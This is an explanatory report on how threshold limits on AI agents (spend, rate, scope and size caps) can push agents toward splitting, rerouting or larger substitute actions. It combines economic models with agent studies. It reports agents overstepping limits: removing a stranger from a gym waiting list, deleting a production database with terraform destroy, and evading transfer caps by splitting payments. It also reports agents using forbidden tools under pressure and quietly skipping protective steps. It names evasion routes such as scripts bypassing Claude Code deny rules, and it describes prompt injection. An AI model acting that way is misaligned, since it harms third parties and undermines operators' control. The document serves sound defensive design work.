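# How spending, rate and scope limits on AI agents can lead to larger, riskier actions

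## Threshold limits and what can follow a blocked action

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. The people and companies that run agents usually limit what they can do, for example how much money an agent spends, how often it acts, which files and accounts it can reach, or how large any single action can be. The only effect of a limit may be to stop an action that nobody wanted. But the agent still has its task after the refusal, and it may finish the task in another way that is bigger or riskier than the action the limit stopped. Whether a limit reduces harm depends a good deal on which of these happens.

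### Agents, tool calls and hosts

Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), which on its own only produces text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a system that relies on such a model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. The model is connected to tools, outside data sources, a memory and some way of planning. Operators intend these systems to run without continuous human attention, so often nobody is watching when a limit blocks an action.

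A tool is an operation the model can request, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", and a tool call is one such request with the details filled in. According to *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer Anthropic, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives the inputs. The surrounding application, not the model, then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model gives its final answer instead of requesting another tool.

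That surrounding application, called the host, runs the agent, checks each tool call, and returns the result or the refusal. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the host from the user, who gives the task, and from the tools, which third parties often supply. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, the host must also get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool.

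Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates in some detail how the check works. When the model requests a tool, the software first runs any custom checks the operator has written. It then looks for a rule that denies the call, followed by one that requires a person to confirm it. Next it applies a general mode, such as one that approves file edits automatically, and looks for a rule that allows the call. If none of these steps settles the matter, the software passes the call to an approval function supplied by the operator. A deny rule holds even in the mode that approves nearly everything else. Instructions in the prompt can't loosen the rules either, because Anthropic explains that they affect what the model attempts but not what the software allows. Other systems run the check further from the agent. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a product of Amazon's cloud business, AWS,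 intercepts every action that passes through its gateway, outside the agent's own code.

When the host refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as text. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three hosts, from OpenAI and Google, and found that this text reaches the model in the same form as an error from a broken tool. Only by the wording can the agent distinguish a denial, where policy forbids the action, from a fault, where a permitted action fails for technical reasons. Trying another tool is usually right after a fault, but after a denial it usually means getting around the policy.

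### Four common limits

A threshold limit allows an action up to a set amount and blocks or penalises it above that amount. Most limits on agents block the action. Those that penalise it can impose a flat penalty, which stays the same however far the action goes past the limit.

A spend limit caps the total an agent can spend over some period, such as 300 dollars a month for an agent that orders office supplies. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed digital token USDC, limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month by default. An owner who wants a different limit has to set per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly caps together.

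A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period. PolicyLayer, which sells a service that checks calls between agents and their tools, gives the example of a refund tool limited to ten calls a minute. Because each request counts the same regardless of its size, a rate limit can encourage batching, which means combining many small actions into one large one.

A scope limit restricts what the agent can access. For example, a calendar assistant may be able to read only its own user's calendar. The Australian Signals Directorate lists a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings as a typical case of permission granted too broadly. Unlike the other limits, a scope limit has no obvious number, but it fits the definition if the allowed amount is treated as zero for everything outside the permitted area.

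The last kind caps the size of a single action. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a good example, in a language (Cedar) for writing access rules. One named employee can process refunds, up to 500 dollars each, and the system denies any request that no rule permits. (The rule as coded tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly 500 dollars would fail, although the stated requirement is "$500 or less".)

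Operators often combine several limits. Fireblocks, which provides custody for digital assets, recommends a cap on each payment, an hourly or daily cap on the total, a list of approved recipients, and human approval for payments above a set amount. Its payment agent has no spending limit in its own code. Fireblocks enforces the limits when the agent submits a payment for signing, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the machine the agent runs on.

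### Why operators set limits at all

The case for limits is that they bound the damage without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

A size limit can stop a simple error, such as an agent misreading an order and trying to refund 7,000 dollars instead of 700. Agents can also get stuck in loops. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how a small flaw in coordination between several agents can make them repeatedly replan and hand tasks to each other, making more and more tool calls until the system runs short of resources. Attackers can also hijack an agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads and then follows. In another scenario from the Directorate's guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and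 approve payments without triggering an alert. Security specialists call the extent of such damage the "blast radius".

A faulty or hijacked support agent limited to 500 dollars per refund and ten refunds a minute can still lose 5,000 dollars a minute, or 300,000 an hour. A ceiling of 2,000 dollars a day would cap the daily loss at that amount, whatever the agent did with the refund tool. Fireblocks similarly recommends keeping an agent's balance small, because the balance caps the worst-case loss even if the operator got every other rule wrong.

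But each bound applies only to the calls its limit covers. The daily ceiling on refunds doesn't restrict what the agent does with its other tools after a refund fails.

### Five things that can follow a refusal

Suppose a customer service agent has the 500-dollar refund limit, which allows refunds of exactly 500 dollars. A 700-dollar item in a customer's 2,400-dollar order arrived broken, so the company owes the customer 700 dollars. The agent requests that refund, and the host denies it. AWS's *policy integration* guide includes a nearly identical test, in which the system should deny a 750-dollar refund request.

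The agent may first try the same call again. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of a system that checks agents' tool calls against formally verified rules, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct denied actions, close to two attempts each. Repeating the refund call fails because the amount has not changed. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, observed coding agents under enforced restrictions and found that some retry, some take another route and some give up. There are five outcomes to distinguish for the refund.

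The agent may stop, or it may tell the customer that a person has to approve the refund and pass the request on. Some hosts build this in. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes runs that pause at a sensitive tool call until someone approves or rejects it. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop and escalate by default whenever they are uncertain. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of operation and lets the developer choose the response. In "Ask" mode, the agent requests the missing permission from the user. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a workaround that avoids the forbidden resource, or asks the user how to proceed. Asking takes time and requires someone to be available to answer.

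An agent blocked by a limit may complete only part of the task. For example, it may refund 500 dollars to a customer who is owed 700. This is tolerable if the agent reports the shortfall, but slightly unfair to the customer if it marks the case as closed.

Splitting means replacing a blocked action with several smaller ones that each fall within the limit. The agent issues two refunds of 350 dollars instead of one for 700 dollars. Both go through because the rule in AWS's example checks only the amount of each refund, not the running total. A daily ceiling below 700 dollars on total refunds would have blocked the second one.

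Rerouting means reaching the blocked result by a path the limit does not cover. If the agent also has a bank transfer tool with no limit on it, it can send the customer 700 dollars that way. Such gaps are common, and vendors document some of them. In Claude Code, a rule that denies writing to a folder stops the built-in file tools and the usual shell commands, but a script the agent runs can still open the files and write to them. Circle warns that its checks cover only requests sent through Circle, so a party that already holds an allowance from the wallet can spend it without passing those checks. An effect-level limit is meant to close this gap by applying to a result whichever tool produces it.

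When the host blocks an action, the agent may respond with a larger substitute, meaning a bigger or riskier action than the one refused. Suppose the host blocks a 700-dollar refund, but the agent also has a tool that cancels an order and returns the full price, with no cap on the amount. If the agent cancels the whole order, the customer gets the 700 dollars plus another 1,700 for goods that arrived in perfect condition. A substitute can also be riskier without paying out more money. An agent with access to its own settings could raise the refund limit to 5,000 dollars and then pay exactly 700, but later mistaken refunds could be ten times as large as the old limit allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

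### The claim under test

The claim is that a threshold limit sometimes causes an agent, or the person using it, to take a larger or riskier action than would have happened without the limit.

The comparison at the end matters most, because not every evasion proves that limits backfire. With no limit, the agent would have refunded 700 dollars, so 700 is the figure to compare with, not zero or 500.

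| After the refusal | Money paid out | Gets past the limit? | Larger or riskier than a plain 700-dollar refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or asks | 0, or 700 with approval | No | No |
| Does less | 500 | No | No |
| Splits | 350 + 350 | Yes | Same amount, though harder to spot in the records |
| Reroutes | 700 by bank transfer | Yes | Only if the other path has weaker checks or is harder to undo |
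| Larger substitute | 2,400 | Yes | Yes |

When an agent splits an action or reroutes it around a limit, the limit has no effect in that instance. The company is roughly where it would have been without the limit, minus the effort of setting it up, and an operator might reasonably tolerate that. When the agent substitutes a larger action, the company is worse off than if it had never set the limit. Rerouting can also have this result. For example, a bank transfer that nobody can recall is riskier than a card refund of the same amount, so if the agent would have used the card refund without the limit, the limit has increased the risk.

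A limit can lead an agent to take larger actions and still be a good idea. Suppose an agent receives a hundred false claims for $700 each and would be fooled by all of them. Without a limit, the company loses $70,000. With the limit, suppose the agent stops in 95 cases and cancels a $2,400 order in each of the other five, so the company loses $12,000. The limit increases the loss in five cases but saves $58,000 overall. Evidence that larger substitutes happen is therefore not enough to judge a limit, because they cancel its benefit only if they are frequent and large enough.

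It can be hard to establish even that a limit caused an agent's action, as a widely reported case from August 2026 shows. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), an Australian man named Andrew set the agent software OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book several weeks ahead (months, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026), well past what the gym's system was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had removed another customer from the list while testing what it could do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added, in a notice the day after the story broke, that the agent could not reverse the removal.

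Booking past the window was only an evasion, since the agent made the same booking it would have made without the window. The waiting list existed because the class was full, not to limit what an agent could do, so removing a stranger from it was not clearly a larger substitute for a blocked action, even though it harmed a third person and nobody had asked for it. The removal also followed a new question from Andrew, and no account includes a refusal just before it. The Directorate classifies the episode as specification gaming, its term for an agent finding a shortcut that technically meets the goal but defeats the intention. Agents can do that without any limit. In the Directorate's own example, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Showing that a limit caused the gym episode would require running the same agent on the same task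 without the limit, and nobody has reported such a run.

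## Predicting when a limit makes a larger action more attractive

Without a matching run, nobody can be sure what a limit did in a particular case, but fairly simple arithmetic can show in advance which limits are likely to cause trouble. A limit can make a larger action more attractive because the penalty stops growing once the agent crosses the line, because every request carries a fixed cost, or because the limit blocks the small way of doing a task and leaves a much bigger one open. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real agent.

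### A penalty that stops growing

Suppose an agent buys advertising for a company and tries to get the highest score. Let x be the size of a purchase in thousands of dollars. The purchase brings in 20√x and costs x, so it is worth 20√x − x to the agent. The square root means that each extra thousand brings in less than the one before. The first brings in 20 thousand, and the hundredth only about one thousand.

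With no limit, the agent should keep buying until one more unit brings in only what it costs. The slope of 20√x is 10/√x, which equals 1 when x = 100. A purchase of that size has a net value of 200 − 100 = 100.

Now suppose the company subtracts 1 from the agent's score for every unit it buys. This is a graded penalty, one that grows with the size of the action. The purchase is now worth 20√x − 2x. The best size is where 10/√x = 2, so √x = 5 and x = 25, and the purchase is worth 100 − 50 = 50.

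Then the company replaces the graded penalty with a cap of 10 and a flat penalty F for going over it. The agent has two options worth considering:

- If it stays within the cap, it should buy the full 10, because the value is still rising at that point. That gives 20√10 − 10, or about 53.2.
- If it crosses, it pays F whether it buys 11 or 100. F therefore has no influence on how far to go, and the best size is 100 again, worth 100 − F.

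The agent stays at 10 if 53.2 is more than 100 − F, so F must exceed about 46.8. If F is lower, the agent goes to 100.

| Size of purchase | No limit | Graded penalty of 1 per unit | Cap of 10, flat penalty of 40 | Cap of 10, flat penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 53.2 | **53.2** |
| 25 | 75 | **50** | 35 | 15 |
| 100 | **100** | 0 | **60** | 40 |

(Bold marks the agent's best choice in each column.)

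With a flat penalty of 40, the agent buys four times as much as it did under the graded penalty. It also has no reason to exceed the limit slightly, since no purchase size between 10 and about 55 is better than staying at 10.

However, the agent would also have bought 100 with no limit at all, so a flat penalty that is too low doesn't change the purchase in this example. The increase from 25 to 100 comes from removing the graded penalty. Something similar could happen at a company that used to question every extra thousand dollars and now requires one signature for anything over ten thousand.

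Lowering the cap can also lead the agent to take a larger action. To keep the agent at a cap of c, the flat penalty has to exceed (10 − √c)², which is 46.8 for a cap of 10 and 60.3 for a cap of 5. If the flat penalty is 50, the agent respects a cap of 10, but it jumps to 100 when the company lowers the cap to 5 without changing the penalty.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) argued that heavy punishment for small offences can do very little to deter large ones, or can even encourage them. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal 5,000. Stigler's principle was that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence", where marginal deterrence means discouraging someone from committing a worse offence in place of a lesser one. It requires the expected penalty to keep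 rising with the gain from the offence. Stigler shows this formally with the economist Gary Becker's equation for an offender's expected gain, which always increases with the size of the haul if the fine and the chance of detection stay fixed.

The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the punishment, so it can rise with the size of the action even if the punishment is flat. Suppose the advertising agent loses 200 points whenever an auditor catches it over the cap, and the chance of an audit is half a percent for each unit bought. The expected penalty is then 25 at 25 units and 100 at 100 units. The best purchase over the cap is worth 50, so the agent stays at 10 units and keeps its 53.2. In a related result, Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) finds reason to make punishments rise more steeply with harm when the authorities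 are equally likely to catch every kind of offender, so that people whom the law fails to deter at least choose the less harmful act. It finds that equal punishments are best if the authorities can direct effort at each act separately.

Some evidence suggests that people respond this way. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) combined the sentences of a sample of US inmates with data on maximum punishments and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. Steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes, which fits Stigler's argument, though states differ in many other ways that could affect both. Economists have also applied the idea to three-strikes laws, as in *I'd Rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, and to value-at-risk limits, which cap a trader's estimated loss on a bad day.

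Income tax data show more clearly how people behave near a cutoff. In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem studied points in Pakistan's tax system where a slightly higher income brings a sudden jump in the tax bill. More taxpayers than expected reported incomes just below these points, and fewer than expected reported incomes just above them. That fits the gap between 10 and 55 in the advertising example. But an earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, adds that frictions made the response much weaker. The data are also mainly evidence of people staying below a cutoff, and they don't show anyone moving far above it.

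### A fixed cost for every request

Batching comes from the fixed overhead of each request. Factories have a similar fixed cost for each production run, and the 1913 lot-size formula gives the best number of parts to make at once.

Suppose an agent has to get 100 changes to a website approved each month. Call this number D. Each approval costs K in time and effort, and holding back a finished change costs h = 0.5 a month. If the agent submits changes in batches of Q, it needs D/Q approvals, which cost KD/Q. On average Q/2 changes are waiting, and this costs hQ/2. Bigger batches reduce the first cost and increase the second, and the total is lowest where the two are equal:

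KD/Q = hQ/2, so Q = √(2DK/h)

With K = 1, the best batch is √400 = 20 changes, and the agent asks for approval five times a month. If the operator adds more forms and reviewers until K = 9, the best batch is √3,600 = 60 changes, and the agent asks five times every three months. Its total cost is then 30 a month, compared with 50 if it kept using batches of 20.

A rate limit can have this effect without anyone weighing trade-offs. If the host allows two requests a month and all 100 changes have to go through, the batches will average 50.

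Whether larger batches do harm depends on how far a fault spreads, because the same 100 changes reach the website each month either way. Suppose one change in a hundred is faulty. If a fault spoils only the change it is in, the company loses an average of one change a month whatever the batch size. If one fault brings down the whole batch, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.99^20) and a batch of 60 has a 45% chance. Moving from 20 to 60 then slightly lowers the average number of failed batches, from 0.91 to 0.75 a month, but raises the average number of changes lost from 18 to 45. An operator who counted only failed batches would conclude that the stricter approval process had worked.

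Software teams seem to behave roughly as the formula predicts. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google's research programme on software delivery, reports that when outside boards or senior managers must approve changes, teams slow down and release larger batches less often. DORA's data linked this to more failed changes and did not support the idea that formal outside review reduces failures. The guidance also warns of a vicious cycle in which an organisation responds to failures by adding approvals, which make the batches even larger.

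*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covers more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. It found that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, and that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected no changes all year.

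These figures are weaker evidence against batching than they seem. If one major change replaces three ordinary ones, the chance of at least one incident falls from about 4.7% to 3.8%, so the case against batching depends on how bad each incident is. People at the firms also blamed the failures on complexity and on changes they couldn't break into smaller parts, rather than on the burden of approval. The regulator found that firms with long-established governance had fewer problems, so the review doesn't support a case against controls in general.

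The pricing of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how a limit on the number of requests can encourage larger ones. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that a session with Copilot's coding agent would use one "premium request" from the user's monthly allowance, however many files the agent modified. *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, written by a developer, advised combining jobs because asking for an analysis of 30 documents counts as a single request. By the spring of 2026, GitHub was reporting that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the price of the plan. It had recently added weekly limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and from June it replaced request counts with charges based on tokens. GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could previously cost the user the same.

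In this case the person batched the work, and the agent received a bigger job. GitHub attributes its costs to longer and more parallel sessions in general and doesn't estimate how much batching contributed. AI tools may also produce large batches for unrelated reasons. DORA's *Working in small batches* notes that developers often optimise AI tools to generate large, complete features, which are hard to review and test. An operator who sees an agent submit a very large change therefore can't assume that the approval process caused it.

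Stigler noticed a version of the same problem among criminals. If each theft carries a 10% chance of conviction, a thief who commits ten small thefts has a 65% chance of being convicted at least once, compared with 10% for a thief who commits one large theft. A thief therefore does better with a few very large thefts, unless the police try harder to solve large crimes, which they normally do. A monitoring system that is as likely to flag a small request as a large one gives an agent's user much the same incentive to make a few large requests.

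### A blocked small action and an open large one

In the coarse alternative mechanism, a limit removes the precise way of doing something and leaves only a crude one. Of the three mechanisms, this one most easily makes a limit worse than no limit.

Suppose an agent clearing out old files tries to delete 120 of them, and the host blocks the deletion because it exceeds a size limit. The only other way to clear the files is to reset the volume, a section of storage that the computer treats as a single disk. This volume holds 40,000 files. Suppose also that all 120 deletions would have been mistakes, which is the assumption most favorable to the limit.

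Without the limit, the company loses 120 files each time. With it, the company loses nothing if the agent stops and 40,000 files if the agent resets the volume. If r is the share of blocks that end in a reset, the average loss with the limit is 40,000r files per block. The limit therefore increases the average loss when r is greater than 120/40,000, or 0.3%. For example, if the agent stops after 996 of 1,000 blocks and resets the volume after the other four, the average loss is 160 files.

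The break-even point is lower if most of the blocked deletions would have been fine. If only one in ten was a mistake, the limit saves 12 files per block on average, and resets have to stay below about 0.03% of blocks. Backups raise the break-even point. If the company can recover nine in ten files after a reset, a reset loses 4,000 files, and the limit breaks even at 3%.

For the 700-dollar refund, where the substitute was cancelling a 2,400-dollar order, the same calculation gives 700/2,400, or about 29%. A refund limit can therefore be worth having even if the agent substitutes fairly often, while a limit on deleting files may not be, even if substitution is rare. The difference depends on the size of the worst action still open relative to the one the limit blocks, which an operator can often estimate before the agent runs.

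A case from February 2026 shows how large the gap can be. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a written record of what exists. The record was missing from Grigorev's new computer, so the agent created duplicates of existing systems. It began deleting the duplicates one at a time, but then wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy", and explained that this would be cleaner and simpler. That command removes everything in the record, and the agent had loaded an older record that also covered a live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automatic backups. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev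 couldn't see.

The agent went from a precise method to a crude one after an obstacle. But Grigorev doesn't say what the obstacle was, and it may have been a technical fault rather than a limit. Grigorev also saw the message and let the command run because it sounded reasonable. So the case is good evidence that coarse alternatives are available and look sensible at the time, but much weaker evidence of how often a limit leads to one.

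### When a cap works

A cap works when the penalty exceeds the agent's gain from crossing it. In the advertising example, a purchase of 100 is worth 46.8 more than a purchase of 10, so any flat penalty above 46.8 is enough. A host that refuses purchases over the cap has the same effect as an unlimited penalty, and it reduces the purchase from 100 to 10.

This holds only if the agent has no easier way around the limit. If it can open a second advertising account with no cap, and the time and effort of doing so amount to a penalty of 5, then the effective penalty is 5, however strictly the host limits the first account. An effect-level limit on the company's total advertising spending would prevent this workaround.

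Operators often can't close every route, and then it helps to leave a small one open. The agent with 120 files to delete is much less likely to reset the volume if it can move them to a holding folder that a person empties later. Even splitting can be useful, because an agent that deletes the files in six lots of 20 defeats the cap but leaves the other 40,000 files in place. An operator who also blocks splitting, without providing another small route, may make the reset more likely.

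The effect of a limit also depends on whether the agent can drop the goal. If its instructions accept a list of the files it couldn't delete, it has little reason to look for another way to delete them. If only an empty folder counts as success, every remaining route becomes more attractive. Allowing partial success can also keep actions smaller. The lot-size formula gave a batch of 60 because all 100 changes had to go through each month. If the added burden of approval leads the agent to submit only the 25 most useful changes, the best batch size is √(2 × 25 × 9/0.5) = 30.

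An operator may not need all of these conditions. A cap that closes every route to the result will hold against even a very determined agent, although the work may not get done. The other two conditions matter more as the cap leaves more routes open, and most caps on agents with general tools probably leave some open.

### Agents that don't maximise anything

Economics written about thieves and factories may not apply to language models, which aren't utility maximisers. Nothing inside a model computes 20√x − x, and the same model may act differently when the wording of its task changes slightly.

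The objection applies strongly to the flat-penalty example. That argument works only if the agent learns of the penalty, through its training or its instructions, and responds to the size of the penalty. The argument is safer when made about the people and companies that use agents, since they see what they are charged.

The other two mechanisms require only an agent that tends to finish its task when something gets in the way. A rate limit produces larger batches whenever the same work has to fit into fewer requests, even if the agent calculates nothing. An agent can also end up at a coarse alternative by picking at random from the options that remain.

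Suppose that in 1,000 runs with no limit, an agent deletes the 120 files directly in 979, stops and reports in 20, and resets the volume in one. If the host then blocks direct deletion and the agent chooses between the remaining options in the same proportions as before, it resets the volume in one run out of 21, or about 48 in 1,000. Resets become about 48 times as common because the usual option is gone, even though the agent has no preference for large actions and hasn't compared any costs. The average loss rises from about 157 files per run to about 1,900.

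Economists have long known that results like this don't depend on rational choice. According to Peck (2004), Becker showed in 1962 that demand for a good can fall when its price rises even if consumers are irrational, whether they choose at random or try to stick to what they did before. In the random version, as Moscati and Tubaro describe it in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, consumers are equally likely to pick any combination of goods that uses up their budget. A higher price puts some combinations out of reach, so the average purchase falls even though consumers don't compare their options. A limit likewise changes which actions are available, and therefore the average result.

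The same reasoning supports hard caps. An agent that picks a purchase at random between 0 and 100 spends 50 on average. If the host makes anything above 10 impossible and the agent picks at random from what remains, the average falls to 5, whether or not the agent understands the cap or cares about it.

The file example assumes that, after a refusal, the agent chooses among its remaining actions in the same proportions as before. This is its weak point, because reading the refusal may make a language model much more likely to stop. If it stopped 999 times for every reset, the limit would be well worth having. But a persistent agent gets many chances to choose badly. Davidovich and colleagues found that runs in which a coding agent hit a network block averaged 10.5 denials. With that many denials, a 0.03% chance of a reset at each one adds up to a risk of about 0.3% for the whole run.

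## What agents do when a limit stops them

For the agent clearing out old files, the value of a size limit depended on how often a blocked agent goes on to do something worse than the action that was blocked. Researchers have watched agents run into obstacles in tens of thousands of test runs, but few of those runs were designed to measure how often this happens. In most of them, the agent tries another route or simply keeps working on the task after a refusal or an error.

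The experiments that come closest to comparing the same task with and without a limit mostly block the agent with a technical fault rather than a limit. Agents take riskier actions in those tests. In the few tests of spending caps, by contrast, agents spend less and get less done.

### How often agents give up

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each agent was a model paired with the software that runs it, and it tried each task three times at each of three policy levels. The open level gave agents administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also made most of the disk read-only and restricted each agent to 205 approved internet domains and its vendor's servers.

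Every agent did worse at the strictest level than at the open one. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. A larger drop in success didn't mean a larger rise in cost. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost only 21% more.

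Seven of the tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy, so we learn little about an agent when it fails them. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents under restrictions keep trying and rarely give up.

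This is probably right about agents that give up quickly, but the figures don't show how many agents eventually stopped and explained why. A failed run counted as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on its task. An agent that worked for most of its time and then honestly reported that the network rules made the job impossible would count as having produced a wrong solution.

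The number of blocked actions per run is another sign of persistence. Among the strictest-level runs with complete records, about a third (675 of 2,051) contained at least one blocked action. Most of the blocked actions were the repeated network denials mentioned earlier. Agents that hit the restriction on administrator rights did so only 1.4 times on average, perhaps because there is nearly always another website to try but seldom another way to get those rights. Five tasks produced half of all the blocked actions, so a few tasks strongly affect the averages.

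These agents had little reason to stop, because nobody told them that a policy existed. A blocked website returned a bare error code and a protected folder returned an ordinary write error, so a denial looked just like a fault. The policy also permitted many of the alternatives, such as downloading a package from an approved site when another site was blocked.

Agents persist much less when they know why they were stopped. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested blocked changes that had become unsafe because the underlying data had been updated. Agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when they learned only that a newer version existed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, but after 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and what the current value was.

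### Other routes to the same result

Davidovich and colleagues also studied one agent closely, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna running in the company's Codex software. They ran it on two tasks, 100 times each at the open level and 100 times each at the strictest. At the strictest level, the median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. After reading all 200 restricted runs, they attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, in which the agent gave up on the blocked path and built the tools it needed from source code or found substitute data.

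This is a mostly harmless kind of rerouting, since the agent was still trying to produce the same compiled program or trained model. The 97% comes from one model on two tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents in general evade limits.

The cost matters more to someone setting a limit. Restricting what the agent could reach led it to use more tokens than it would have with no restriction, so a scope limit can cause an agent to exhaust a budget that looked generous when the operator set it. Nothing in the study suggests that the extra tokens did any damage beyond the bill, but the study wasn't designed to measure damage.

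The agents in Lian and colleagues' experiments were told when policy was the reason a tool call failed. In each of 43 scenarios, one tool call failed and a second tool could produce exactly the same effect. On the 35 everyday requests, nine models switched to the second tool in 3% to 30% of runs after a policy denial and in 17% to 67% after a fault. When the failure came with no reason, they behaved much as they did after a fault. A plainly worded denial therefore stops most models most of the time, but they are far more likely to switch if the denial comes with a suggestion of another tool.

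Models were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Without any suggestion to do so, they bypassed 20% of the denials of high-risk actions, such as disabling multi-factor authentication or exporting all customer records. But Lian and colleagues chose the second tool to match the first in effect and scope, so a model could not have taken a larger action in these scenarios.

An agent can also bypass a limit without ever running into it. In a smaller test with real software, the host blocked the agent from moving a customer file into a folder shared with an outside vendor, but had no rule against copying the file there. In 15 of 20 runs, GPT-5.4 nano copied the file straight away and never received a denial. The limit probably had no effect in these runs, and the model would have copied the file anyway, though the result would look like evasion to someone checking the folder afterwards.

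*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank with a cap of 1,000 dollars per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting payments to get under it. The paper tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in 1,500 trials. With ordinary requests, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of trials, and Mistral in none. When the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rates were 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. In the paper's worked example, the agent handles a request for 2,000 dollars by making two transfers of 1,000. The recipient gets the same amount as from a single transfer of 2,000, so the agent evades the cap but doesn't take a larger action.

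The bank trials are weak evidence of how agents react to a refusal. Yu and colleagues wanted to measure the agent's willingness to break a stated rule, so they gave it the same information whether or not the system had blocked its transfer. The worked example is also hard to reconcile with that design. With blocking on, the same model given the same prompt attempted a single transfer of 2,000 dollars. Its first call should have been the same with blocking on or off, because the researchers used settings that should make a model's output repeatable. The trials seem to show little more than that these two models often ignored a cap they could read.

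### Riskier actions after a fault

In the experiments where agents did turn to riskier actions, the obstacle was usually a failure rather than a rule. Lian and colleagues describe one such experiment, from *Recovery Gone Too Far* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which an ordinary fault such as a rate limit leads the agent to use a substitute tool. Whether this oversteps the task depends on the circumstances. For example, if an agent overwrites the shared copy of some code with its own version, this is harmless when nobody else has changed the shared copy, but it can delete a colleague's work when someone has. Agents overstepped in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios.

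That range describes situations in which the substitute was already dangerous. The chance that a rate-limited agent will do damage also depends on how often such a substitute is available, so an operator can't read the range as that chance. The range does support the worry about coarse alternatives, since agents often take one when it is available and the precise tool fails.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents will use a forbidden tool when the safe one fails. Each of its 979 scenarios offers two tools for the task, a safe one and one that the instructions forbid, with an explanation of the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish only by using the forbidden one. Meanwhile, the agent receives increasingly urgent messages about, for example, deadlines, money or scarce resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored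 79.0% under pressure on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model picks the forbidden tool. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings.

These models are from 2025, and the urgent messages seem to account for much of the effect. Scores were much lower without them, even though the safe tool still failed. An operator who sets a tight limit and also stresses that the work must be finished today is recreating the worse of the experiment's two conditions.

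*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 kinds of task that included a protective step, such as scanning a report for sensitive data before uploading it or backing up a file before changing it. The study made the protective step fail in some runs and introduced faults at random in others. Agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%) when the protective step failed, compared with 9 of 247 (4%) when faults were random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

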